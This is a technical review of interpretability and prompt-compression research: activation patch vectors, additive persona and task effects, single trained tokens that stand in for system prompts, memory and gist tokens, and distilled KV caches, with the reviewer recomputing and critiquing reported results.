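Ordinary activation patching copies a state to the same layer in another run. Ardoin and colleagues instead searched over pairs of layers, training M on some of the tasks for one epoch per pair. Extracting at a middle layer and inserting at an early one worked best. The best pair in a coarse search was extraction at layer 10 and insertion at layer 4, and a finer search changed these to layers 12 and 2.

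They suggest that middle layers contain more abstract information about the task, and that early insertion leaves more layers to process it. Since the placeholder comes before the query, the vector can affect later tokens only through attention. This can happen in 30 layers if the vector is inserted at layer 2, but in only 12 if it is inserted at layer 20. Sia and colleagues also found that, for translation, Llama 3.1 8B needs access to the examples in a prompt up to about layer 14. A vector inserted later would miss most of the layers in which the model normally takes in the task.

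Copying within one layer forces a compromise between these two advantages. In an ordinary run, what the model has computed about the instruction by layer 12 can't reach the query until layer 13. The patch vector makes this information available ten layers earlier, which may be one reason it restored so much more than the same-layer patches of Bigoulaeva and colleagues. But those patches involved no training, and the models were different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layers.

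The choice of placeholder made little difference as long as the token was neutral. Position mattered more, and accuracy fell as the insertion moved away from the placeholder, towards either the start of the text or the answer. Some of that loss may occur because patching another position overwrites a token the model needs, such as one that marks the start of the user's message.

### Keywords and punctuation

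The weights wᵢ show which activations contribute to the patch vector. Ardoin and colleagues generated 100 paraphrases of a question about a company's industry. The token with the largest weight was "industry", "field" or "sector" in 85% of the paraphrases and the final punctuation mark in another 10%. The question mark ranked second in 75% of the paraphrases. In prompts with chat formatting, some of the formatting tokens also received large weights.

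They relate the weight on punctuation to attention sinks, but the evidence that punctuation collects information from the preceding sentence fits better, because M learned its weights from their effect on the answers. A weight is only a rough measure of a token's importance, because each activation contributes wᵢhᵢ, and one with a large norm and a small weight can contribute more than one with a small norm and a large weight. The patch vector also has a high cosine similarity with the activations of the keywords, but this is nearly inevitable because those activations have the largest weights in the sum. Testing each token's importance would require leaving it out and measuring the loss of accuracy.

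A vector built by hand comes closer to such a test. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Ardoin and colleagues used the instruction about capitals, followed by a colon, and chose the weights themselves:

v = Σ 0.1 · i · hᵢ + 6 · (h_capital + h_city + h_colon)

The first term gives later tokens more weight, and the second emphasises two keywords and the colon. The resulting vector was scaled to a fixed length of 100,000 and inserted at layer 2, at the first colon of queries like ":France:". The model then named the right capital 85.1% of the time. The first term alone reached 56.4% and the second alone 80.2%, so three tokens supplied most of the information needed for the task.

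The vector is so long that what each layer adds at this position hardly changes its direction. The length itself does little harm, because each layer rescales a state before using it. But the later layers probably all receive nearly the same mixture, so most further processing would happen at the tokens that attend to the vector, and very little at the placeholder.

The same recipe failed in the chat model, where accuracy was about 6% whichever layer received the vector. The 85.1% was also measured on queries from the training set, after the tokens, weights and length were chosen by hand. The hand-made vector shows that middle-layer activations can set a task when inserted at an early layer, without any training, at least for one task in one model. In the chat model, only the learned weights worked.

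### How much can one vector hold?

The weighted sum did worse on ARC-Easy with smaller models. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller models have shorter activations, which can hold less information from the prompt. They give the length as 1,024 numbers for Llama 3.2 1B, 2,560 for Qwen3.5 4B and 4,096 for the two 8B models. The figure for Llama 3.2 1B is wrong. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives 2,048 and lists 32 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, which multiply to the same number. *Turbo Connection* (2026) also uses 2,048.

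The correction leaves the order of the models unchanged, but it reduces the difference between the two Llama models from a factor of four to a factor of two. The smaller models may also be less able to use an unusual input. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers instead of 32, so fewer layers can use the vector. The four models differ in so many ways that the length of the activations is only one possible cause.

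Another experiment by Ardoin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They dropped the compressor and trained a single vector by gradient descent to handle several tasks. The user's message contained a task number and a query, such as "Task 3: Italy", and the model had to get the meaning of each number from the vector. Accuracy showed no clear decline with up to nine tasks, even in Llama 3.2 1B, so a vector of 2,048 numbers can hold more than one simple instruction.

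This test measures something different from compression, however. No prompt produced the vector, so its success doesn't show that the activations of a prompt contain nine tasks, or that a weighted sum could preserve them. It shows that some vector exists from which the model can recover them. The vector also has to convey very little if the model already knows how to perform each task. The number of ways to assign nine of the 11 tasks to nine numbers is

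11 × 10 × 9 × … × 3 ≈ 20 million

Specifying one of them takes about 24 bits, while 2,048 numbers stored with 16 bits each take up 32,768.

### Persona and task effects nearly add up

All the tasks so far have short answers that are either right or wrong. A persona, such as an engineer who cares about reliability, instead affects what the model writes throughout its reply. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as asking Karl Marx to comment on a universal basic income. For each combination, Xu also ran the persona with a neutral task, the task with a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person"), and both neutral versions together. With h(persona, task) as the state at a given token and layer, the two effects and the predicted state are

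persona effect = h(persona, neutral) − h(neutral, neutral)

task effect = h(neutral, task) − h(neutral, neutral)

prediction = h(neutral, neutral) + persona effect + task effect

If the persona and the task combine additively, the prediction should match the state the complete prompt produces. Xu overwrote the true state with the prediction and computed the KL divergence between the original and altered output probabilities over ten tokens. The table shows the median divergences for Gemma 2 2B over 12 combinations of famous personas and short tasks.

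| Position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

Making the substitution in the early and middle layers barely changed the output. Two small Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern. With longer personas and more varied tasks, the median for Gemma at the last prompt token was 0.072 at layer 10 and 0.229 at layer 14. In that set, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.818 at layer 14. The persona and task effects had a cosine similarity of only 0.171, so they lie in largely separate directions.

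The sum is only an approximation of the state. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.818, even the best rescaling of one leaves an error of

√(1 − 0.818²) ≈ 58%

of the other's length. Xu notes that the interaction between persona and task can be large in this sense although the substitution has little effect on the output.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar discrepancy with cues about the user's race, gender or age. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, they could reliably reconstruct the change in the last token's activation from the changes each cue caused alone. But the film recommendations changed 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. They measured the change in recommendations by the cosine distance between plot summaries, and such distances need not add up even if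 the underlying effects do. Near-additivity in the activations is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer changes.

### The persona text does most of the work

The KL values may also be low because the persona text stays in the prompt in all these runs. The layers above the substitution can read it again through attention, so they may correct an error in the state at layer 6. This would also explain why the KL divergence grows when the substitution is made at a later layer, which leaves fewer layers to correct the error. Substituting the neutral state, with neither effect added, would show how much of the apparent accuracy comes from this correction.

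Xu's second experiment has the same weakness, but includes a control that reveals it. For eight long personas and three tasks, Xu checked whether an 80-token reply contained at least one word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer.

| Condition | Persona text in the prompt | Replies with a typical word |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Yes | 16 of 24 |
| State replaced by the additive prediction | Yes | 14 of 24 |
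| Persona effect subtracted from the state | Yes | 15 of 24 |
| Task only | No | 1 of 24 |

Replacing the state at the last prompt token with the predicted state preserved the persona in most replies. Subtracting the persona effect from that state did too, so the first result can't show that the state carries the persona. Whether a reply kept the persona depended on whether the persona text was in the prompt.

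The direct test of replacement removes that text. Xu gave Gemma 2 2B the same tasks with the neutral persona and overwrote the state at the last prompt token at layer 14. Without a substitution, the median KL divergence from the output with the full persona was 3.05. With the additive prediction it was 2.84, and with the true activation from the run with the persona it was 2.64. Since the full prompt would score 0, the share of the gap recovered is

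additive prediction: (3.05 − 2.84) / 3.05 ≈ 7%

true activation: (3.05 − 2.64) / 3.05 ≈ 13%

Even the exact state recovers very little, so the additive approximation is not the main problem. Inserting the prediction at three to nine layers between layers 6 and 22 didn't help either, with medians from 2.81 to 3.04. Xu concludes that the model gets the persona from the whole persona text through the KV cache as it writes.

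This result may also be less surprising than it looks, because the measure covers ten tokens and the altered state directly determines only the first. If the divergence were spread evenly over the ten tokens, correcting the first one completely would remove 10% of it. To correct the others, the model would have to retrieve the persona from the altered position instead of from the text, where it normally finds it.

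Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, found more direct evidence that a model reads its persona back from the cache. In a long conversation, Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but edited the stored keys and values of the model's earlier replies at layers 32 to 47, moving them towards the usual assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original cache and "language model" all ten times with the edited one. Changing only the cache therefore changed the persona, although this was a small test with one conversation and one question, and the persona came from the model's own replies instead of a written description.

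A vector taken from a persona description can still have some influence if one adds it to the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, took the state at the last token of a description of a concise speaker and added it at a middle layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B. This shortened replies by about 19 characters on average, from about 200. Zhao reports that vectors from other personas kept 94 to 99% of the effect, which would make the vector almost useless as a representation of a particular persona. Those percentages compare raw scores, however, and on the measure of style a random vector would score 93% by the same calculation. Counting only the improvement over the random vector gives a different picture:

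| Vector | Style score | Share of the concise vector's gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.704 | 100% |
| Extremely terse | 0.700 | 91% |
| Honest | 0.687 | 64% |
| Skeptical | 0.675 | 38% |
| Random | 0.657 | 0% |

The vector carries some information about the particular persona, mixed with a component that persona descriptions share. Both the model and the effect are very small, so this is weak evidence about personas in larger models.

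### Why one vector works and the other does not

A patch vector recovered 97% of the gap on familiar tasks, while a true activation recovered only 13% of the gap for personas. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this difference, but neither study varied them one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

One difference is where the vector is inserted. The patch vector of Ardoin and colleagues sits before the query and enters at layer 2, so every later token can attend to it in nearly all layers, much as it would to an instruction. Xu's vector enters at the last prompt token, at layer 14. By then the model has processed the task under the neutral persona, and only the generated tokens can attend to the new state, in the remaining layers. The surrounding text also differs, because Xu's neutral persona stays in the prompt and continues to influence the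 reply, while no other instruction competes with Ardoin and colleagues' placeholder.

Another difference is that Ardoin and colleagues used training to choose the weights that made the right answers most likely, while Xu computed the vector using only addition and subtraction. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured how much training can matter on seven short-answer tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared task vectors and function vectors from eight-example prompts against a vector they trained directly for each task, inserting all the vectors at layer 16.

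| Vector | At the last token | At the fourth token | At the last five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 37.8% | 2.2% | 18.0% |
| Function vector | 37.3% | 2.7% | 31.9% |
| Trained vector | 83.5% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The extracted vectors were useless at the fourth token, but the trained vector lost only about five points there. An early position is therefore not an advantage by itself, because the vector has to suit the position. Since the trained vector is not computed from a prompt, it shows what the model can respond to but not what a prompt's activations contain. It may also carry little more than the set of possible answers. A vector trained on one true/false task scored 46% on another such task, which is about chance, and close to zero on the five tasks with other answers.

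The third difference is that naming a capital takes only one or two correct words, while a persona has to influence every sentence. Once the model has written "Rome", the vector has no more work to do. The measures add to this difference, because string matching checks only the answer, while the KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities of ten tokens. A patch vector that leads the model to name the right capital 85% of the time could still produce probabilities with a high KL divergence from those produced by the full prompt.

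Length can't be an absolute barrier, since trained input embeddings can carry a persona through long replies. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, also replaced written instructions with a vector in open-ended replies. They trained a copy of the model to turn an instruction, for example to use C++ syntax, into a vector, using about 16,000 instructions. They then added this vector at every token position at layer 20, so the model didn't have to retrieve it from one place. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on following the user's request, following the instruction and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three gave the final score. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

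| Method | Instructions seen in training | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the instruction alone | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Vector from the instruction and the model's activations on the request | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.091 |

As with the weighted sum, familiar instructions worked better than new ones. On new instructions, the vector computed from the instruction alone reached 58% of the written instruction's score, and the vector that also depended on the user's request reached 86%. But the second vector has to be recomputed for every request, so it can't serve as a fixed replacement for a prompt that many requests share.

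## Can one trained embedding replace a long system prompt?

To replace a fixed prompt with a vector, researchers can take the vector from the prompt's activations, or they can start with random numbers and train them until the model behaves as it would with the prompt. Even slow training can be worthwhile if the same long system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules, precedes every conversation.

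### From soft prompts to a token for one prompt

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) traces the idea to two methods from 2021. In prefix tuning, Li and Liang put trained vectors in front of the text at every layer of a frozen model. This matched full fine-tuning on text-generation tasks while training only 0.1% as many parameters. Prompt tuning, by Lester and colleagues, is simpler because it trains vectors only at the input, where they take the place of token embeddings. Its performance caught up with that of full fine-tuning as models grew larger.

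With e as the trained vector, q as a query and a₁, a₂ and so on as the tokens of a labelled answer, prompt tuning minimises

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | e, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Gradient descent passes the error back through the frozen network and changes only e. This loss doesn't include a written prompt, because the labelled answers define the task.

To replace a particular prompt, an embedding must be trained to reproduce either the prompt's text or its effect on the answers. Because the embedding is optimised directly rather than built from the prompt's activations, it can lie anywhere in the embedding space. That gives it a better chance of working than the weighted sum of Ardoin and colleagues, which could only mix those activations, but each new prompt needs its own training run.

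### Three stages of training

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, trained one such vector for each system prompt while keeping the language model frozen. They call it the Behavior-Equivalent Token, or BE token.

The first stage happens once per model and produces a helper vector r, which acts as a command to repeat the preceding text. The model receives a text X followed by r, and training on about 1 GB of text lowers

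helper loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | X, r, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The second stage trains the BE token e to stand in for the prompt in front of this command. If the prompt's tokens are s₁, s₂ and so on, the loss is

reconstruction loss = −Σ log P(sⱼ | e, r, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁)

Because r already tells the model to repeat something, e should only have to supply the content.

The third stage is distillation, in which one run of a model learns to imitate another. The model first answers a query with the full prompt in place. It then processes the same answer with e instead of the prompt, and training brings the two sets of predictions together:

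distillation loss = average over t of KL(P(· | prompt, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | e, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁))

Both distributions use logits divided by 2, which gives the less likely tokens more influence. This stage needs example queries but no labelled answers.

In practice the last two stages run at the same time, with a weight of 0.1 on reconstruction and 0.9 on distillation. Afterwards the helper vector is dropped, and the model receives only e and the user's query.

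### How much of the prompt's effect returns

Dong and colleagues tested the token on two main benchmarks. RoleLLM has 95 characters, each with a system prompt, averaging about 337 tokens, that describes a personality and a way of speaking. GPT-4o compares each reply with one that GPT-4 wrote, and the score is the share of comparisons won. GSM8K consists of math word problems, and its prompt of about 1,584 tokens contains worked examples. The last column below is calculated from the scores.

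| Model and benchmark | No prompt | BE token | Full prompt | Share of full-prompt score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, RoleLLM | 17.67 | 46.71 | 47.56 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RoleLLM | 41.77 | 66.51 | 65.42 | 102% | 105% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RoleLLM | 60.37 | 66.17 | 69.29 | 95% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B, RoleLLM | 38.75 | 92.87 | 94.50 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 42.01 | 42.97 | 43.57 | 99% | 62% |
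| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 70.19 | 74.37 | 74.32 | 100% | 101% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.67 | 81.71 | 81.98 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 69.97 | 83.15 | 82.42 | 101% | 106% |

The paper reports that the token retains about 98% of the prompt's performance. But Llama 3.1 8B keeps 87% of its RoleLLM score without a prompt, so retaining 95% means recovering only 65% of the gap between no prompt and the full prompt. The shortfall remains with Qwen3 30B as judge, where the full prompt adds 26 points instead of 9 and the token recovers 58% of that gain. The result for Qwen3 4B is much stronger, because the prompt raises the win rate by 56 points and the token recovers nearly all of that. For the smallest model on GSM8K, the token recovers 62% of the gap, but this means little because the gap is only 1.6 points.

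The abstract reports the 98% alongside a compression ratio of up to 3,000, but that ratio comes from a third benchmark, which tests dialogue in the style of Harry Potter. This benchmark is scored by perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy), where lower is better. A token trained from a two-example prompt scored 20.3, while the prompt itself scored 26.1. A faithful substitute would score about the same as the prompt, so training probably also stored information about this kind of dialogue in the token. The ratio of 3,000 comes from a four-example prompt, for which the comparison has no full-prompt score.

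The test queries also come from the same datasets as the training queries. If the training queries seldom trigger a rule in the system prompt, the token could fail to encode that rule without lowering the test score.

The savings are easier to establish. In a typical case, training one token took as much computation as the token saves over about 481 requests. Training on 100 to 180 queries was enough. The time until the first word of the answer fell by 10 to 23% on RoleLLM and by 28 to 59% on GSM8K, where the prompt is longer.

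### Why a token that reproduces the prompt fails as a prompt

The simplest way to put a prompt into a vector is to train the vector until the model writes out the prompt's text. Such a vector is called a memory token. Dong and colleagues compared it with other training targets, with these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the vector was trained to do | RoleLLM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No vector and no prompt | 60.37 | 73.67 |
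| Reproduce the prompt (memory token) | 21.41 | 2.46 |
| Reproduce the prompt after the helper vector | 19.45 | 2.45 |
| Produce labelled answers (soft prompt) | 46.69 | 74.24 |
| Match the full-prompt predictions | 55.12 | 76.64 |
| Match the predictions and reproduce the prompt directly | 51.05 | 73.87 |
| Match the predictions and reproduce the prompt after the helper vector | 66.17 | 81.71 |
| Full prompt, no vector | 69.29 | 81.98 |

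The memory token is much worse than having no prompt. Dong and colleagues explain that a prompt telling the model to speak like a pirate changes how it speaks, whereas a memory token contains the prompt's text together with a command to recite it. That command interferes with whatever the user asks next.

The loss also rewards only a high probability for the prompt's text after e. No user query follows e during training, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model answers one. To replace the prompt, e must give answers nearly the same probabilities as the prompt does, for every query a user might send. A vector can meet this condition without having a low loss, and vice versa.

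The vector trained with the helper but without distillation did just as badly, so separating the command from the content isn't enough by itself. The helper made a large difference once distillation was added, and the combination scored best in all eight pairs of model and benchmark. Its scores also varied less between runs. In Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, five runs of distillation with direct reproduction scored between 7.0 and 41.1, while five runs of distillation with the helper scored between 42.7 and 43.1. Reconstruction seems to help by constraining the vector to keep the prompt's content, while distillation determines what the vector does.

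The soft prompts did poorly for a different reason. They were trained to match the labelled answers instead of the prompted model's own behaviour, and using 16 vectors instead of one lowered the RoleLLM scores of all four models. Since 16 vectors have more capacity than one, the problem must lie in the training.

### How much text fits into one vector

Memory tokens can nevertheless hold a lot of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per passage for up to 5,000 steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold a passage of up to 1,568 tokens. Fan fiction published after the model's release worked as well as old books, so the model wasn't just recalling its training data.

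For sequences of random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The vector lowered the total cross-entropy by nearly the same amount in both cases, which suggests that its capacity is limited by the text's unpredictability, not its length. In ordinary prose, the model can guess many words from the preceding ones, so the vector has to supply only the rest.

"Enough" here means 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got some of them wrong. When Tarasov and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B generate freely from vectors with 99.1% accuracy, only 0.4% of the tokens matched the original. The few teacher-forced errors were concentrated at the first two positions, presumably because the model has little or no earlier text to predict from. After one wrong word at the start, the model continues a different text. In another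 set of runs, accuracy averaged 99.96% under teacher forcing, or less than one wrong token per passage, but only 40% in free generation.

An alternative, progressive cramming, trains the vector on the first token of a passage until the model reproduces it, then on the first two, and so on. It stops when training can't add the next token within a fixed number of steps. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors under teacher forcing. The average rose to 1,697 when the vector had to lie in a 256-dimensional subspace, which was also trained for each passage.

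Free generation from the 1,438-token vectors matched only about 68% of the tokens, even though perfect accuracy under teacher forcing in principle guarantees perfect free generation, because the model never leaves the original text. The mismatch arises because training stops as soon as the right token has the highest logit, and software that computes attention in a different order can reverse a tiny lead. Requiring a clear lead for every token made free generation exact, but the vectors then held only about 600 to 850 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to make the computations for teacher forcing and free generation numerically identical, which should preserve the full length.

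### The damage from a crammed vector

Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether a model can still use a text when a crammed vector of that text is placed before it. The vector added no information because the full text was still in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four continuations, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. With the vector added, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

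The effect was more extreme when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU, a vector trained on the worked examples and the question together reduced accuracy from 63.2% to zero, because no output contained a recognisable answer. A random vector in the same place left accuracy at 62.7%, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't cause the failure. The model may still have been able to answer the questions, since reciting the prompt instead would also leave no recognisable answer.

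To find where the damage arises, the researchers blocked attention to the vector at different layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy to its normal level but left the model unable to reproduce the text. When they blocked it from the last layer downwards, accuracy hardly recovered until the blocked range reached the early layers. Attention to the vector was highest in the late layers, but blocking it in any one of them changed almost nothing, so here too heavy attention was a poor guide to importance.

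In the early layers, therefore, the vector both starts the recitation and disrupts other uses of the text. In this sense, the model can use the text stored in the vector only by reciting it. A BE token also acts on the model from the first layer, but Dong and colleagues didn't run a comparable knockout, so it is unclear whether distillation removes this disruption or makes it useful.

### Why a trained token can carry a persona

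The RoleLLM results contrast with Xu's finding that even the true activation from a persona prompt recovered only 13% of the gap when inserted at the last prompt token. The results differ partly because the measures differ, since a reply can win a style comparison without matching the word probabilities that Xu measured.

As with the patch vector of Ardoin and colleagues, early insertion probably helps too. A BE token is an input embedding, so the model computes keys and values for it at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B each layer has eight key-value heads with 128 dimensions, so the KV cache for this one token contains

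2 × 8 × 128 × 32 = 65,536 numbers

Training controls all of them through the 4,096 numbers of the embedding.

An insertion at a late layer leaves much less for later tokens to attend to. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed the states of Llama 3.1 8B towards a persona at layer 24 or 28 while it was writing. In the main tests, 98 to 100% of the push was gone by the next token. They describe this as a restoring force, but the architecture explains much of it. An edit after layer 28 can't alter the keys and values that the next token uses in the first 28 layers, so it can affect that token's state up to that point only by changing which word the model writes.

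Xu suggests that replacing a whole prompt is closer to using soft prompts, which are learned and use many positions, than to adding and subtracting activations. The BE token shows that one position can be enough for many personas, so training and early insertion are more likely explanations than the number of positions. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

### What the vector shows about the model

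A trained vector such as a BE token shows what the model can respond to, but it doesn't show what the model computes when it reads the prompt, because training selects only for the right output and many different vectors may produce it.

Vectors trained to store the same text can differ widely between training runs. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same passage from different random starting points. These vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, and points on the line between two of them reproduced the text with errors. Tarasov and colleagues found that even from a single starting point, different learning rates led to equally good vectors that were farther from each other than from the start. They also looked for a common code by training a 256-dimensional subspace on 50 passages together. In SmolLM2 1.7B, they could store 742 tokens per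 passage this way, but fewer than nine when they used the same subspace for 50 new passages. Vectors for behaviour might be more consistent. Researchers could test this by comparing BE tokens from different runs, or by comparing the states at the query with the token and with the full prompt.

Trained tokens also seem better at selecting knowledge a model already has than at adding new knowledge. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained an embedding on texts that define a concept, replacing the concept's name with the new token. A memory token is the special case with one text and the token at its beginning. With several definitions, the vector can't fit just one text, so it has to capture what they have in common.

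One of the concepts was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. Llama 3.1 8B recast 23% of faulty sentences without an instruction, 62% when told to apply the token's technique and 20% when told to avoid it. The written definitions raised this to 94%, but they led the model to "correct" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the token. The model's replies included a follow-up question 98% of the time with the token and 63% with the definitions.

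A token for the Eiffel Tower, trained on its Wikipedia article, let the model answer questions about the architect and location. A token for an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo conveyed that it was a famous tower in Uruguay, but the model made up names, dates and heights. This was a demanding test because the invented article was 35 pages long, far more than one vector can hold word for word.

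The same distinction matters for interpreting the RoleLLM scores. The characters include Jack Sparrow and the cartoon pony Twilight Sparkle, whom a language model's training data may cover well. A BE token could achieve much of its effect just by identifying the character. Comparing it with the four-word prompt "You are Jack Sparrow" would show how much of the longer description it carries. A company's system prompt, with prices and rules that were not in the training data, would be a harder test.

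## What do more tokens, stored caches or weight changes keep of a prompt?

Training a separate vector for every prompt is slow, and a single vector seems to add little information that the model doesn't already contain. Some researchers instead train a model once to compress any prompt. Others give the compressed prompt more room by storing it in several tokens, a shortened KV cache or the model's weights.

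### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained the language model to do the compression itself:

1. They added a new "gist" token to the vocabulary and placed one or more copies between the instruction and the input, for example between "Translate to French" and "The cat".
2. They changed the attention mask so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction.
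3. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instruction data. With this mask, the model can follow an instruction only if it moves the necessary information into the gist tokens' keys and values.
4. After training, the model reads a new instruction once. The software stores the gist tokens' cache and discards the rest.

The mask forces the model to process the instruction before the input arrives, so the method shows only that a model can learn to do this, and ordinary models may not.

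Mu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 130,000 examples. ChatGPT then compared this model's replies with those of a model trained without the mask, so a 50% win rate means equal quality.

| Instructions | No instruction | One keyword | One gist token | Gap recovered by gist token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 31.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 92% |
| New, from the same source | 25.4% | 29.3% | 49.7% | 99% |
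| New, written by people | 22.2% | 24.6% | 45.8% | 85% |

The gist token carried much more of the instruction than its keyword, which was "salary" for a request to write a letter asking for a higher salary. Using ten gist tokens instead of one didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

The paper reports compression of up to 26 times, achieved by replacing instructions of about 26 tokens with one token. This is little evidence of how well the method would compress a system prompt of several thousand tokens. The time saved was small, at most 4.2%.

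*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to long documents. Its AutoCompressors turn each segment of up to 2,048 tokens into 50 summary vectors, which serve as a soft prompt for all later segments. In Llama 2 7B, the perplexity of the next segment was 5.40 with no earlier text, 4.88 with 2,048 tokens of text and 5.11 with the 50 vectors, so the vectors gave 56% of the improvement that the full text gave. A hundred vectors made from 4,096 tokens were about as useful as 512 tokens of plain text.

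*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023) introduced the In-context Autoencoder (ICAE), in which a copy of the model with LoRA adapters compresses the text into a few "memory slots" and the unmodified model answers from them. *KV-Distill* (2025) notes that ICAE still performs worse than using the full text and does poorly at high compression ratios.

### Why gist tokens lose information

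*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan et al., 2026) traces part of this loss to two features of the transformer. First, each gist token attends to the text independently of the others. In ICAE, the attention patterns of different gist tokens were highly correlated, so many tokens collected information from the same passages while other passages got little attention. Second, ICAE passes on only the states from the last layer, where information from earlier layers is harder to recover. When Ye and colleagues trained small compressors on one layer at a time, the last layer gave the worst results. This is consistent with the patch vectors of Ardoin and colleagues, which worked best when taken from a middle layer.

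Their remedy, ComprExIT, leaves the language model frozen and builds the compressed vectors outside it. For each token of the text, it first computes a weighted mix of the token's states from all layers. It then distributes these mixtures over K slots according to a plan Π, where Πₜₖ is the amount that token t sends to slot k. The plan minimises

Σ Πₜₖ (1 − similarityₜₖ), subject to Σₖ Πₜₖ = ρₜ and Σₜ Πₜₖ = 1/K

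Here ρₜ is a learned share for token t. Each token can send only a limited amount and each slot receives the same total, so the slots can't all fill up from the same passage.

The table shows average F1 scores, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, on six question-answering datasets. The texts had up to 512 tokens, and both methods compressed them by a factor of four.

| Model | ICAE | ComprExIT | Full text with a soft prompt |
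|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.16 | 66.55 | 66.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.92 | 72.88 | 73.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.41 | 76.48 | 75.92 |

Removing parts of ComprExIT gives more direct evidence than overlapping attention, which doesn't prove that the gist tokens store the same content. In the 1B model, replacing the shared plan with local attention lowered the score from 66.55 to 61.94. Using only the last layer lowered it to 49.35, and using only layer 9 of 16 lowered it to 63.89. Both problems therefore seem real. In the 8B model, ComprExIT scored higher than the full text, which, as with the patch vectors, must partly reflect what the compressor learned in training. At 16-fold compression, ComprExIT's lead over ICAE in the 1B model shrank from about ten points to under four.

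A simpler way to spread gist tokens over a text is to fix their positions. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) placed them at the end of every sentence and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to read earlier sentences only through them. The model was thus trained to store information at the end of each sentence, a role that other researchers had looked for in full stops.

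The original model scored 100% on a recall test. With one, two, four and eight gist tokens per sentence, it scored 1%, 30%, 90% and 95%. On questions about long documents, the model scored 36.5 with one gist token per sentence, compared with 37.3 for the original. One token can therefore keep the general content of a sentence but lose nearly every exact detail. The gist tokens' fixed positions also made the model sensitive to punctuation. When labelled examples had no full stop after the label, the model compressed each label together with the next question. Adding the full stop nearly doubled the score.

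A compressor keeps more exact information when it is trained for one kind of task. *Compressing Sequences in the Latent Embedding Space* (Xu, Harvill and colleagues, 2026) merged every four token embeddings into one and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B to read the result. The model had to decide whether one node in a written-out tree was the parent of another, and the question could be about any two nodes. Compression lowered accuracy only from 99.98% to 98.46%, after training on more than two million examples of this task.

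### Shortened KV caches

A compressed cache can store much more information at each position than an input vector can, because a researcher can set the keys and values in every layer directly.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained such caches by gradient descent while the model stayed frozen. A cache trained to predict a document's text reproduced it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of question poorly. Memory tokens fail in a similar way, and distillation was the solution in both cases. For the caches, it used questions and answers that the model wrote about parts of the document. Across the paper's benchmarks, the model performed as well with these distilled caches as with the full text, using 38.6 times less memory on average. Training one cache took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

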